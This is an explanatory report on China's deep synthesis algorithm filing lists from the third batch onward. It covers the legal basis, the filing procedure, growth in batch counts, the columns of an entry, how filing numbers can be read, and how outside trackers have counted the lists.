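# China's deep synthesis algorithm filing lists from the third batch onward

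## What are the lists, and who has to file?

In China, companies that offer certain kinds of algorithms to the public must report them to the state, a procedure called filing (备案). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the procedure and publishes lists of what companies have filed. One series of lists, published in numbered batches, covers algorithms that generate or alter text, images, sound and video, which Chinese law calls deep synthesis (深度合成). The first batch appeared in June 2023, the second in September 2023, the third on 5 January 2024, and the nineteenth on 30 October 2026.

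The legal basis is a set of rules that the CAC issued jointly with the ministries for industry and public security in November 2022, and that took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the Deep Synthesis Provisions, defines the technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. Six groups of examples follow:

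- written text and dialogue
- speech, including text-to-speech and voice conversion
- music and other sound
- faces and bodies in images or video, including face swaps
- other image work, such as generation, enhancement and restoration
- digital humans and virtual scenes

The examples are not exhaustive, and "deep synthesis" covers much more than deepfakes. It includes customer-service chatbots and tools that repair old photographs.

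### Providers, supporters and the public opinion test

Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires two groups to file. A service provider is an organisation or person that offers a deep synthesis service, and it must file if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A technical supporter supplies the technology behind someone else's service, such as a speech model that an app calls through an API (an interface between programs). Supporters must follow the same procedure "by reference" to the rule for providers. After filing, both must display their filing number prominently on their website or app, with a link to the published information.

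A firm that is both provider and supporter for the same algorithm has to file separately in each role, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, the law firm Zhong Lun's guide to filing for AI-generated content. A firm that buys the technology and offers it to end users must file as a provider even if its supplier has already filed, so several entries can share one underlying model. Within a corporate group, the subsidiary that controls the algorithm can file for the others. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a practice note from the law firm Guantao, Wang and Yang calculated that providers outnumbered supporters by about three to one in the first seven batches.

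In practice, the phrase about public opinion and mobilisation excludes few services. The filing rules do not define it. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, borrows a definition from 2018 rules on safety assessments. That definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-programs, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people for a particular activity. In Xie and Zhao's experience, a service may meet the test if its audience is open and unspecified, or if users can comment, leave messages or post. Wang and Yang read the test more broadly and say that any service that provides information to the public may qualify. Law firms sell help with filing, so they have a reason to advise caution, but the two firms'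 readings agree.

A company that sells only to businesses may also have to file. Xie and Zhao warn that under the 2023 rules on generative AI, which use the same test, a product sold to a company may still count as public if that company offers it to its own customers. A beta test with enough users may count too.

The word "domestic" (境内) in the lists' titles refers to where a service is offered, since Article 2 applies the Provisions to deep synthesis services within China's territory, whoever owns the company. The lists therefore include foreign firms. The August 2024 batch included the American computer maker HP, according to Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* in the South China Morning Post. In July 2026, two services that run on phones, Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, joined the separate list for generative AI, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

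### From online form to filing number

The Deep Synthesis Provisions contain no procedure of their own. Article 19 borrows it from older rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated into English. Put together with the practical steps that Zhong Lun describes, a filing runs like this:

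1. The company enters its own details in the CAC's online system, within ten working days of starting the service. Officials approve these details by hand before the company can continue.
2. It submits information about the algorithm, with a self-assessment and a text for publication.
3. A provider adds the products that use the algorithm. A supporter describes how it delivers its technology.
4. If the materials are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish it. If something is missing, they must refuse within the same 30 days and explain why.
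5. The CAC includes the algorithm in a batch.
6. The company reports any change to the filed information within ten working days. If it ends the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

Lawyers report a slower process. Xie and Zhao say it usually takes two to three months because officials often ask for corrections, and Zhong Lun warns of more than two months. Publication can add to the wait, since the CAC typically released a batch every two or three months in 2023. The date of a batch therefore does not reliably show when an algorithm went into use.

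It is less clear which office reviews the filings. The 2022 rules name the national and provincial internet regulators together and set no order between them. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for local companies, describes a provincial review followed by a central one, but only for generative AI services. For algorithms, it says that the company's details are approved and then the algorithm is filed, but it doesn't assign either step to a province.

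On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) shut its old algorithm filing system and opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services (*关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026). All nineteen batches predate the switch.

### Two other lists, and a chatbot that needs more than one

The CAC keeps two other lists that are easy to confuse with this one.

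| List | What companies file | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and similar algorithms | Algorithms for personalised feeds, ranking, search and dispatch | Algorithm rules, in force March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis | Algorithms that generate or alter content | Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force January 2023 |
| Generative AI services | Services offered to the public, usually with the name of a model | Interim Measures on generative AI, in force August 2023 |

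The older list began in August 2022. The 2022 rules cover five types of algorithm, and deep synthesis legally falls within one of them, "generative or synthetic". Wang and Yang attribute the separate publication of deep synthesis filings to regulatory priorities rather than a technical boundary. By August 2024, the deep synthesis list had 1,919 entries and the older list had 448.

Each entry on the generative AI list is a service, and the review goes deeper than for the deep synthesis list. According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, a provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, and then the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) carries out a second technical review. Applications that call a model already on the list need only register (登记) with the local office. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications,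 according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

One model can lead to three deep synthesis filings, one generative AI filing and one registration. Suppose a company trains its own language model and opens a chatbot to the public. The company files the algorithm as a deep synthesis provider because the service is public and Article 23 lists question-and-answer dialogue as an example of deep synthesis. If it also sells access to the model through an API, it files again as a technical supporter. The chatbot is also a generative AI service, so it goes through the provincial and central reviews for that list. If a second company builds a homework helper on the same model, it must make its own deep synthesis filing as a provider, but it only has to register locally for generative AI.

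The duty to make two filings developed more through practice than from the text of the rules. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a safety assessment and algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, but it does not name a second kind of filing. So in August 2023 Xie and Zhao discussed only algorithm filing and assessments. Their firm's April 2026 overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), lists generative AI filing or registration as the duty under the Interim Measures, alongside algorithm filing under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

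### Is a filing a licence?

English-language readers have mostly seen the lists described as lists of permissions. Feng wrote that China had "approved" 487 algorithms, under a summary that referred to "whitelists". Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures on the digital economy, described the January 2024 batch as algorithms the CAC had "authorised" (*Published Third CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*). Its entry for the August 2024 batch, *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, is worded more like the law, summarising the CAC's notice as a restatement of Article 19 with 487 "newly filed" algorithms.

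Under the text of the rules, it is wrong to call a listed algorithm "approved". A company may start its service first and file up to ten working days later, which would make no sense for a licence. If the materials are complete, the authorities "shall" accept the filing. The drafters chose filing for algorithms, although Article 13 of the same 2022 rules requires companies that provide online news to obtain an "Internet news information service permit" (translation by Toner and colleagues).

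However, Liu (2025) writes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed, and argues for treating it as a factual administrative act, one that records information without itself granting rights. Another law article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* ("the present state and future direction of filing for generative AI algorithms"), proposes confirming that the filing authorities' duties are to receive materials and check procedure. It also calls for clearer review standards and tighter legal control of the process. A duty to accept complete materials may not constrain officials much if they can keep sending materials back.

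App stores make filing a condition of market entry in practice, even though the law does not treat it as the state's approval of the algorithm. Under Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, they must check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its safety assessment and filing, and they can refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Wang and Yang found that the Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Tencent stores all required a completed filing before they would list such an app. A company that depends on those stores therefore cannot use the ten days' grace after launch.

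The best-known app removal does not clearly show that the filing requirement was being enforced. On 31 July 2023, a large app store took down nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. The CAC had published only one deep synthesis list by then, with 41 algorithms. Wang and Yang identify the store as Apple's and report a possible link to missing filings. But in a message quoted by Xie and Zhao, the store told developers that they lacked the required licences, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which does not run the algorithm filing system.

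Formal penalties for not filing are mild. The Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fines and refer to other laws. Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file faces a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. The authorities must suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. In serious cases where a company obtained its filing with false materials, the authorities impose a fine in the same range and cancel the filing. Wang and Yang note that Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offered companies up to 200,000 yuan for completing a filing, twice the maximum fine for not filing.

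Published enforcement cases often concern duties other than filing. On 16 September 2025 the CAC publicised a group of cases, ten according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. One concerned a Zhejiang company's face-swapping app for photographs and videos. *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the company had not carried out the required safety assessment or clearly labelled the synthetic content. The regulator ordered app stores to remove the app. Safety assessment is a separate duty under Article 20, and the account of the case does not mention a missing filing. Xinhua (2025) likewise described the category as new technology launched without assessment. Digital Policy Alert nonetheless classified the case under "business registration requirement", so readers could mistake it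 for a filing case.

An action in Chongqing in July 2024 comes closer. The local regulator summoned the operators of several websites and ordered them to stop offering generative AI services "without safety assessment and filing". It published few details, and Wang and Yang could only infer that algorithm filing was part of the problem. Because the breach concerned generative AI services, the missing filing may have been the one for the generative AI list. In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three products from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported the complaint that they had failed to label AI-generated content effectively.

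## How many algorithms has each batch added?

The deep synthesis list grew from 280 algorithms after the third batch, in January 2024, to 1,919 after the seventh, in August. Over those seven months, the CAC's publication rate increased from fewer than 50 algorithms a month to about 275. Twelve more batches followed by the end of October 2026. The table has no reliable counts for them, so those cells are blank.

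| Batch | Date | Days since previous batch | Algorithms | Running total | Algorithms per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 20 June and 1 September 2023 | | 83–160 | 83–160 | |
| 3 | 5 January 2024 | 126 | 120–197 | 280 | 29–48 |
| 4 | 18 February 2024 | 44 | 266 | 546 | 184 |
| 5 | 11 April 2024 | 53 | 394 | 940 | 226 |
| 6 | 12 June 2024 | 62 | 492 | 1,432 | 242 |
| 7 | 5 August 2024 | 54 | 487 | 1,919 | 275 |
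| 8 | 1 November 2024 | 88 | | | |
| 9 | 20 December 2024 | 49 | | | |
| 10 | 12 March 2025 | 82 | | | |
| 11 | 19 May 2025 | 68 | | | |
| 12 | 14 July 2025 | 56 | | | |
| 13 | 11 September 2025 | 59 | | | |
| 14 | 6 November 2025 | 56 | | | |
| 15 | 7 January 2026 | 62 | | | |
| 16 | 12 March 2026 | 64 | | | |
| 17 | 6 May 2026 | 55 | | | |
| 18 | 17 July 2026 | 72 | | | |
| 19 | 30 October 2026 | 105 | | | |

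The dates come from a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. In its summaries, Digital Policy Alert also calls the December 2024 and March 2025 lists the eighth, though they are the ninth and tenth in order.

Feng gives the counts for the fourth to seventh batches, and 41 for the first, but the range for the third batch is calculated. The fourth to seventh batches add up to 1,639, which leaves 280 of the 1,919 algorithms for the first three. China Money Network's *China’s Tech Giants Lead Among 546 Registered AI Algorithms* gives an undated total of 546 since June 2023, which matches 280 plus the 266 in the fourth batch. Subtracting the first batch's 41 from 280 leaves 239 for the second and third together. Feng also reports that until August 2024 every list was longer than the one before, so the third batch was larger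 than the second and had at least 120 algorithms. The second had at least 42, so the third had at most 197.

The running total counts published entries, including those for services that companies have since closed, so it does not measure how many algorithms are in use.

### The rise to mid-2024

Each monthly figure is the batch's count divided by the number of days since the previous batch, then multiplied by 30.4, the average number of days in a month. These figures measure how fast the CAC listed algorithms, which may differ from how fast companies submitted them.

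The CAC published about 14% more algorithms per month in the seventh batch than in the sixth, so growth had not stopped in August 2024. Feng noted that the seventh list ended the run of ever-longer lists, with five fewer algorithms than the sixth, but it also covered eight fewer days.

The biggest change came earlier, between the third and fourth batches, when the monthly rate rose roughly four- to sixfold, depending on where the third batch falls in its range. It then rose by about half over the next three batches.

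The eighth batch is the first test of whether the growth lasted. It came 88 days after the seventh, so it would have needed about 790 algorithms to match the seventh's daily rate. If it had 490, the rate would have fallen by more than a third, even though the list would be about as long as the sixth and seventh.

### From irregular dates to every other month

In 2024 the gap between batches ranged from 44 to 126 days. From March 2025 to July 2026 the CAC published a batch in every odd-numbered month, nine in total. Most of the gaps between these nine were eight or nine weeks.

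No batch appeared in September 2026. The nineteenth came on 30 October, 15 weeks after the eighteenth, the longest gap since the 18 weeks before the third batch. A regular schedule makes batches easier to compare but does not indicate their size.

### How the generative AI list compares

The CAC's separate list of generative AI services is better documented for 2025 and 2026. Companies had filed 439 services by 30 June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). The total was 611 by 1 November, according to *State Internet Information Office* (2025) from the news-flash site GMT8 Press, and 748 by the end of the year. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025), published a few days before the year ended, is consistent with the last figure.

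For 2026, the two-monthly additions come from four places:

- March and April: 72 services, from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*
- May and June: 120, from the financial newspaper 证券时报's *国家网信办：5月至6月新增120款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*
- July and August: 124, from 程 (2026), in *国家网信办：7至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*
- September and October: 133, from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also gives the total of 1,245

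Working backwards from 1,245 fills in the totals between. The figures marked "calc." assume that no services left the list in the meantime.

| Date | Services filed | Added since previous row | Added per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | | |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 172 | 43 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 137 | 69 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 (calc.) | 48 (calc.) | 24 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 (calc.) | 72 | 36 |
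| 30 June 2026 | 988 (calc.) | 120 | 60 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 (calc.) | 124 | 62 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 67 |

The jump at the end of 2025 and the dip that followed probably reflect when filings were completed around the new year. From November to February, the rate averaged about 46 algorithms a month, close to the 43 a month of the preceding period. The lasting increase began in May 2026.

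Even at its recent pace, the generative AI list grows about a quarter as fast as the deep synthesis list did in mid-2024. More than three years after the Interim Measures took effect, it had 1,245 services, a number the deep synthesis list passed within a year of its first batch. But the two lists count different things, and many tools on the deep synthesis list are much simpler than a chatbot.

Local registrations of applications have grown faster than filings. There were 306 by 1 November 2025 and 955 a year later. Local offices registered 49 in March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and 224 in September and October, according to the CAC. Filings and registrations together totaled 2,200 by the end of October 2026, not much more than the deep synthesis list had reached over two years earlier.

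### Why did the batches grow?

Cai Peng, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, told Feng in August 2024 that the lists were growing because the workflow between the regulator and applicants had become clearer. If both sides learn what a complete submission needs, they exchange fewer documents, and the same officials can accept more filings.

This explanation fits the jump in February 2024 well. A backlog that the CAC began to clear faster is a more plausible cause than a sudden, severalfold rise since the autumn in the number of algorithms Chinese companies had to file. But Cai is one lawyer who sees the process from the applicants' side, and the publication dates alone can't confirm the account. Confirming it would require each company's submission date, to see whether the wait became shorter.

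A cleared backlog would also produce a burst followed by a decline, but there was no decline up to August 2024. Either the workflow kept improving or more filings were coming in, and probably both. Large companies were adding AI functions to their existing products, and each new algorithm could mean another filing. Feng's examples from the seventh batch include a portrait generator in Baidu's photo storage app, a search algorithm in Tencent's WeChat and a writing assistant in DingTalk, Alibaba's office software. Local subsidies for filing may also have increased the number.

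DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that became famous in early 2025, cannot explain any of this growth, because the CAC had published nine batches before then. Products built on DeepSeek's models could have enlarged later batches, but filing takes about two months or more, so few would have made the tenth batch, on 12 March 2025. The eleventh, on 19 May, is the first in which a large effect would be likely. Comparing the monthly rates before and after that date would test this.

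The generative AI figures only weakly support a DeepSeek effect. If many companies had rushed to build on its models, registrations of applications that call an existing model should have risen quickly. There were 233 by the end of June 2025, according to MLex, and only 73 more by 1 November. The much larger increase came in 2026. These figures may miss a surge in the first half of 2025.

Enforcement is another possible explanation for the 2026 increase in generative AI filings. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April, and filings rose from 72 in March and April to 120 in the next two months. Some companies may have filed to avoid removal. But reviews take long enough that many of the services that completed filing in May and June had probably applied before the campaign started. The later rise in registrations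 fits the campaign's timing better. Whether the deep synthesis batches also grew is unknown.

Review capacity could limit growth even if companies kept submitting more algorithms. The seventh batch's higher monthly rate counts against a ceiling of about 490 per list, which the nearly equal sizes of the sixth and seventh batches might suggest. If capacity were the limit, the monthly rate would stay steady over several batches and applicants would wait longer.

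Between July and October 2026, while deep synthesis applicants waited for the nineteenth batch, companies completed 257 generative AI filings, more than in any other four months in the table. The gap therefore does not look like a general slowdown at the CAC. Officials may have shifted their attention to generative AI filings. The CAC was also about to replace its filing system, and the nineteenth batch came out ten days before the new system opened, so preparations for the switch may have caused the delay. The CAC's notices don't show which explanation is correct. Because of the long gap, the nineteenth batch would need about 950 algorithms to match the monthly rate of August 2024.

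## What does an entry disclose, and what stays hidden?

Each entry in a deep synthesis list is a table row with a serial number followed by seven columns, and their contents depend on the filer's role.

| Column | Service provider | Technical supporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm name (算法名称) | A name that often combines a brand with a type of output | Same |
| Role (角色) | Service provider | Technical supporter |
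| Company (主体名称) | The legal entity that filed, which may be a subsidiary | Same |
| Product (应用产品) | The apps, websites or mini-programs that use the algorithm | Empty |
| Main use (主要用途) | A very brief description | A very brief description |
| Filing number (备案编号) | A code of 21 digits | Same |
| Remarks (备注) | Probably little used | Probably little used |

The product column is empty for some entries because only providers are asked to name their products on the online form. Trivium China, a research firm, copied the records into a spreadsheet in April 2025 for its analysis *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. The spreadsheet shows the same split, listing an app or website only for tools aimed at consumers. It is meant to contain everything the CAC has released about each record but has no field for remarks, so the remarks column in the filing lists probably contains little.

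Trivium labels the two kinds of entry "B2C" and "B2B", which is only roughly right. Alibaba's DingTalk has business customers, but a company that offers an AI function to DingTalk's users is still a provider.

The lists have no column for the technique an algorithm uses. Zhong Lun points out that the filing form puts "generative" and "deep synthesis" algorithms under one type, so only the name and description distinguish a face-swapping tool from an essay-writing tool.

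### Four entries from August 2024

*积极布局算法备案，AIGC 落地再提速* (倪, 2024), a note from the brokerage Huajin Securities, reports that the AI company StepFun filed a "Step1X multimodal content generation algorithm" for four products, the website and app of Yuewen (跃问) and the website and app of Maopaoya (冒泡鸭). Since the entry names products, StepFun must have filed as a provider. The entry also shows that the two brands share one algorithm, which generates more than one kind of content. It does not show whether the "algorithm" is one model or several working together, how large it is or how many people use it.

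Another row lists Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, as the product for the "Xiaohe medical large model algorithm". The product column is most useful in cases like this, because few people would look for a medical model in a short-video app. But none of the seven columns covers how often the model's answers are wrong or whether doctors check them.

Feng reported that Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, filed a multimodal algorithm that generates images and video for corporate clients. This description fits the role of technical supporter. The entry shows that Alibaba sells the capability to other companies, but not which companies buy it. The buyers file their own entries as providers, and those entries have no column for the supplier, so the lists alone don't show how many apps depend on one model.

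HP's entry in the same batch is probably the filing that the law firm Han Kun handled for HP China's "AI Xiaohui", an assistant built into HP's AI PCs. Han Kun, which is advertising its own work, describes HP as among the first foreign brands to complete a filing for such an assistant. The entry shows that a foreign company offers a generative product in China and has filed it. It doesn't show whether HP trained the underlying model or bought access to a Chinese one, which would matter most to someone studying foreign AI in China.

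### How to read a filing number

Comparing several filing numbers shows a pattern. The nine below come from Trivium, and the division into parts is an inference from them, not an official key. Tmall, DingTalk and the food delivery service Ele.me belong to Alibaba, and TAL and Gaotu are education companies.

| Company | Area | Company code | Constant | Year | Last four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
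| Tmall | 330110 | 0465729 | 01 | 22 | 0019 |
| DAMO Academy | 330110 | 5072064 | 01 | 23 | 0035 |
| DAMO Academy | 330110 | 5072064 | 01 | 24 | 0089 |
| DingTalk | 330110 | 3910280 | 01 | 24 | 0025 |
| Ele.me | 310107 | 4291606 | 01 | 24 | 0029 |
| TAL | 110108 | 6676868 | 01 | 23 | 0015 |
| Gaotu | 110108 | 2255677 | 01 | 23 | 0011 |
| Gaotu | 110108 | 2255677 | 01 | 24 | 0023 |
| Gaotu | 110108 | 2255677 | 01 | 24 | 0031 |

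The first six digits match China's standard codes for administrative areas: 330110 is Yuhang district in Hangzhou, 310107 is Putuo in Shanghai and 110108 is Haidian in Beijing. The next seven are the same for all of a company's numbers and differ between companies. The two digits after that are "01" in all nine numbers, so their meaning can't be inferred from this sample.

The two digits after that look like a year, probably the year the company entered the algorithm in the system. They don't seem to be the year the CAC listed it, because Tmall's customer-service chatbot has "22" and the first deep synthesis list appeared in June 2023. Companies could already file "generative or synthetic" algorithms under the 2022 rules.

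The last four digits are harder to interpret. The first three may count a company's filings, and the fourth may be a check digit, which guards against typing errors. Gaotu's numbers would then belong to its first filing, in 2023, and its second and third, in 2024. DAMO Academy's would belong to its third and eighth. A gap in a company's sequence would mean that a filing is missing from the list, perhaps because the company withdrew it, the CAC refused it, or it belongs on the list for recommendation algorithms. Nine numbers are too few to tell whether this interpretation is right, but Trivium's spreadsheet has more than 3,000 that could be used to test it.

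Numbers on the separate generative AI list are easier to read. The one for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, is "ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116", which gives the province, the model's name in Latin letters and a date. Readers can usually tell from the format alone which list a number comes from.

### What companies submit

The row is a small extract from what the regulator receives. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology lists four main documents for an algorithm filing:

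- a signed commitment
- a statement on how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security
- a security self-assessment report
- the text that the company proposes to publish

Zhong Lun describes the contents of the last three, based on practice in 2023. The responsibility statement is about the company more than any particular algorithm. It covers the company's dedicated security department and internal policies for monitoring algorithms, punishing violations, handling emergencies and reviewing ethics.

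The self-assessment report is the most informative document, but the CAC does not include it in the lists. In it, the company describes the algorithm's workflow, data and model, and how staff or software can intervene in its operation. It then assesses the risks, explains its controls and gives a conclusion on security. Deep synthesis providers add sections on content governance, the marking of generated content, the correction of rumours and the protection of users' rights. An outsider judging whether a filed algorithm is safe would start with this report, though it is the company's assessment of itself rather than an independent test.

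Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to supply material on their labels when they file an algorithm or carry out a safety assessment. This requirement comes from Article 12 of *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, the labelling measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies in March 2025. Under the measures, explicit labels are ones that users can see or hear, such as a notice on an image or a spoken prompt at the start of a recording. Implicit labels are stored in a file's metadata and include the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

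Article 12 does not list what the material must include. A company presumably has to show where its explicit labels appear, what it writes into the metadata and how its user agreement explains both, since other articles impose those duties. The 2023 self-assessment already covered content marking, so Article 12 made an existing subject more specific. The thirteenth batch came out ten days after the measures took effect. Because filings usually take two months or more, the fourteenth, in November 2025, is the first that could contain many algorithms filed with the new material, though the list's columns do not show which ones.

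### The public text behind the number

The text that a company proposes for publication gives more detail than its row in the list. According to the Guangzhou guide, the text has four parts: the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it, and for what purpose. Companies must show a link to this text beside their filing number, so a user can reach it from an app without seeing the CAC's list.

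How much the text adds depends on the company. Wanxiang (万相), which offers virtual clothes fitting and tools for online sellers, has a statement on its website, *算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, with the same four headings. Its image algorithm first derives parameters that represent the user's face from uploaded photographs. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, then generates an image from those parameters and the chosen body and clothing data. Finally, the algorithm refines the face. Wanxiang says its text algorithm is based on Alibaba's open-source Qwen and Taobao's Xingchen, with further training on material from online retail. The statement therefore links the product to its suppliers, which the list does not do.

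A company can also write much less. As of 2023, the CAC had set no detailed requirements for the text, and Zhong Lun advised clients to follow industry practice and avoid revealing trade secrets. None of the four headings requires training data, model size or test results.

The online system that opened in November 2026 is meant to let companies submit filings and the public look them up. People can search by company, filing name or number, according to a summary that the news portal Sina attached to IT之家 (2026), *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线*, and labelled as AI-generated. Searching by company would be easier than checking nineteen separate lists. The new system has the same web address as the old one, so links to its front page should still work. The Cyberspace Administration of China did not say in its notice what happens to links to individual filings.

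### Missing algorithms and missing facts

The lists include only accepted filings, so they omit applications that are pending or that the authorities refused. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, also notes that the system does not cover companies' internal tools, non-public research (such as military work) or services that Chinese companies run overseas. A product built for a single business client would be missing too. These omissions follow from the purpose of the rules, which is to monitor AI's effect on public discussion and social stability.

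For listed algorithms, the best technical information usually comes from the developer. DeepSeek, for example, publishes a lot. It releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a technical report for each model. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, it explains that it filters hate speech, pornography, violence and spam out of its training data, and that a small part of the question-and-answer material for later training may be based on what users type. A deep synthesis row has no place for any of this, so a company that publishes nothing can have a row as complete as DeepSeek's.

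### Why one entry can cover several models

Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry, although they differ enough for developers to treat them as separate products. Alibaba's Qwen models also share one entry, as do Moonshot's Kimi models, even though all three companies released several new models in 2025. Trivium counts three records for DeepSeek, which is compatible with Qian's finding because a company can file the same family in more than one role and on more than one list without filing each version.

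Companies must report changes to filed information, so a major new model could in principle call for an update. Qian writes that deep synthesis filing was intended to track model updates, but that only a few developers refiled for them, between 2022 and 2023. The form may be part of the reason, since a company files an algorithm with a name, a purpose and a general account of how it works. If the company replaces its language model with a better one under the same brand, every column of its entry can stay the same, and so can a public description of the method in general terms. The self-assessment report would be more likely to go out of date because it covers the model and data, but outsiders can't see whether the company revises it.

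An entry called "DeepSeek" can cover any number of model generations, while StepFun's "Step1X" would look outdated if the company moved to a model called Step2.

Reported changes are also rare on the generative AI list. For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced one change to an existing filing and did not explain in the notice what had changed. The list has more than 1,200 services, many of them built on models that developers update several times a year, so one change in two months is far too few to be a record of new versions.

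## How have outside trackers counted the lists, and what have they concluded?

Two outside trackers have copied the lists into datasets, and a third keeps a log of the batches.

| Tracker | Data up to | What it records | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivium China | April 2025 | Entries on the deep synthesis and generative AI lists | 3,739 |
| Qian | November 2025 | Entries on the same two lists | More than 6,000 |
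| Digital Policy Alert | October 2026 | The publication of each deep synthesis batch | 19 batches |

Trivium China collected 3,234 records from the deep synthesis list and 505 from the generative AI list. It labelled each record by industry and by any ties the filer had to the state or a well-known company. It calls all of them "generative algorithmic tools", a term that covers both DeepSeek's language model and a program that makes product pictures for online shops. Some labels come from automated searches of Chinese state databases. Trivium checked only a sample of the results, so it expects small errors.

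Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published two datasets, one on generative AI and one on deep synthesis, with an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The generative AI dataset separates models that a company trained or fine-tuned from services that run an existing model unchanged. It builds partly on Trivium's work, so agreement between the two trackers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Qian uses the deep synthesis dataset mainly to study what the leading developers build, and warns that both datasets may miss some entries.

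Digital Policy Alert is most useful for dates. Its summaries misnumber two batches, so it is safer to search for a batch by date. It also labels the first two batches "adopted" and all the later ones "under investigation", although the same rules applied throughout.

Outdated counts can stay in use for months. A January 2026 WIRED article relied on data from April 2025. By the time the article appeared, the CAC had published at least four more batches and, judging by Qian's total, the two lists together had grown by about 60%.

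### Why the totals differ

Trivium and Qian cover the same two lists, so most of the gap between their totals comes from the seven months between their cut-off dates. Narrower figures, such as those for a single company, depend more on which list was counted. Trivium counts 41 records for China Mobile and 38 for China Telecom, both state telecom companies, while Qian counts 3 and 5 models, apparently from the generative AI list alone. For the IT group Inspur, Trivium counts 28 records and Qian counts 7 models.

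Trivium's count of 505 generative AI records also differs from the official total, which was 346 on 31 March 2025 according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The other 159 records are almost certainly applications that companies had registered with local offices. There were 105 such registrations at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 233 by the end of June 2025, so 159 is about right for March.

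The lists contain far fewer companies than records. Trivium found 2,353 different company names and guessed that they belong to about 2,000 companies, since one group can file through several subsidiaries.

Trivium also suspects a few duplicates, but the filing rules cause more double counting, since one chatbot can appear on both lists and more than once on the deep synthesis list. Trivium's count of 3,739 tools "operating" in China is therefore too high.

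### Does Trivium's count fit the official ones?

The first seven deep synthesis batches contained 1,919 algorithms, which leaves 1,315 of Trivium's 3,234 for the eighth, ninth and tenth. That averages about 440 per batch, which is plausible given that the two batches before them had about 490 each.

Trivium's spreadsheet seems to include the tenth batch, which came out only weeks before it. One of its records is a filing by the British consultancy Lifespring, and the filing number has "25" where the year appears to go. The ninth batch appeared in December 2024, so a filing from 2025 must belong to the tenth.

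Trivium also estimated that China was adding 250 to 300 tools a month. The table tests this against the growth of both lists.

| Period | Deep synthesis batches | Deep synthesis, per month | Generative AI, per month | Both, per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to August 2024 | 6 and 7 | 257 | about 29 | about 285 |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 8 to 10 | 183 | about 30 | about 215 |
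| March to November 2025 | 11 to 14 | about 235 | about 59 | about 295 |

The generative AI column includes filings and local registrations, and its first figure is the average for 2024. The last row is the least certain because it uses exactly 6,000 as Qian's total and subtracts the 917 filings and registrations that GMT8 Press reported for 1 November 2025.

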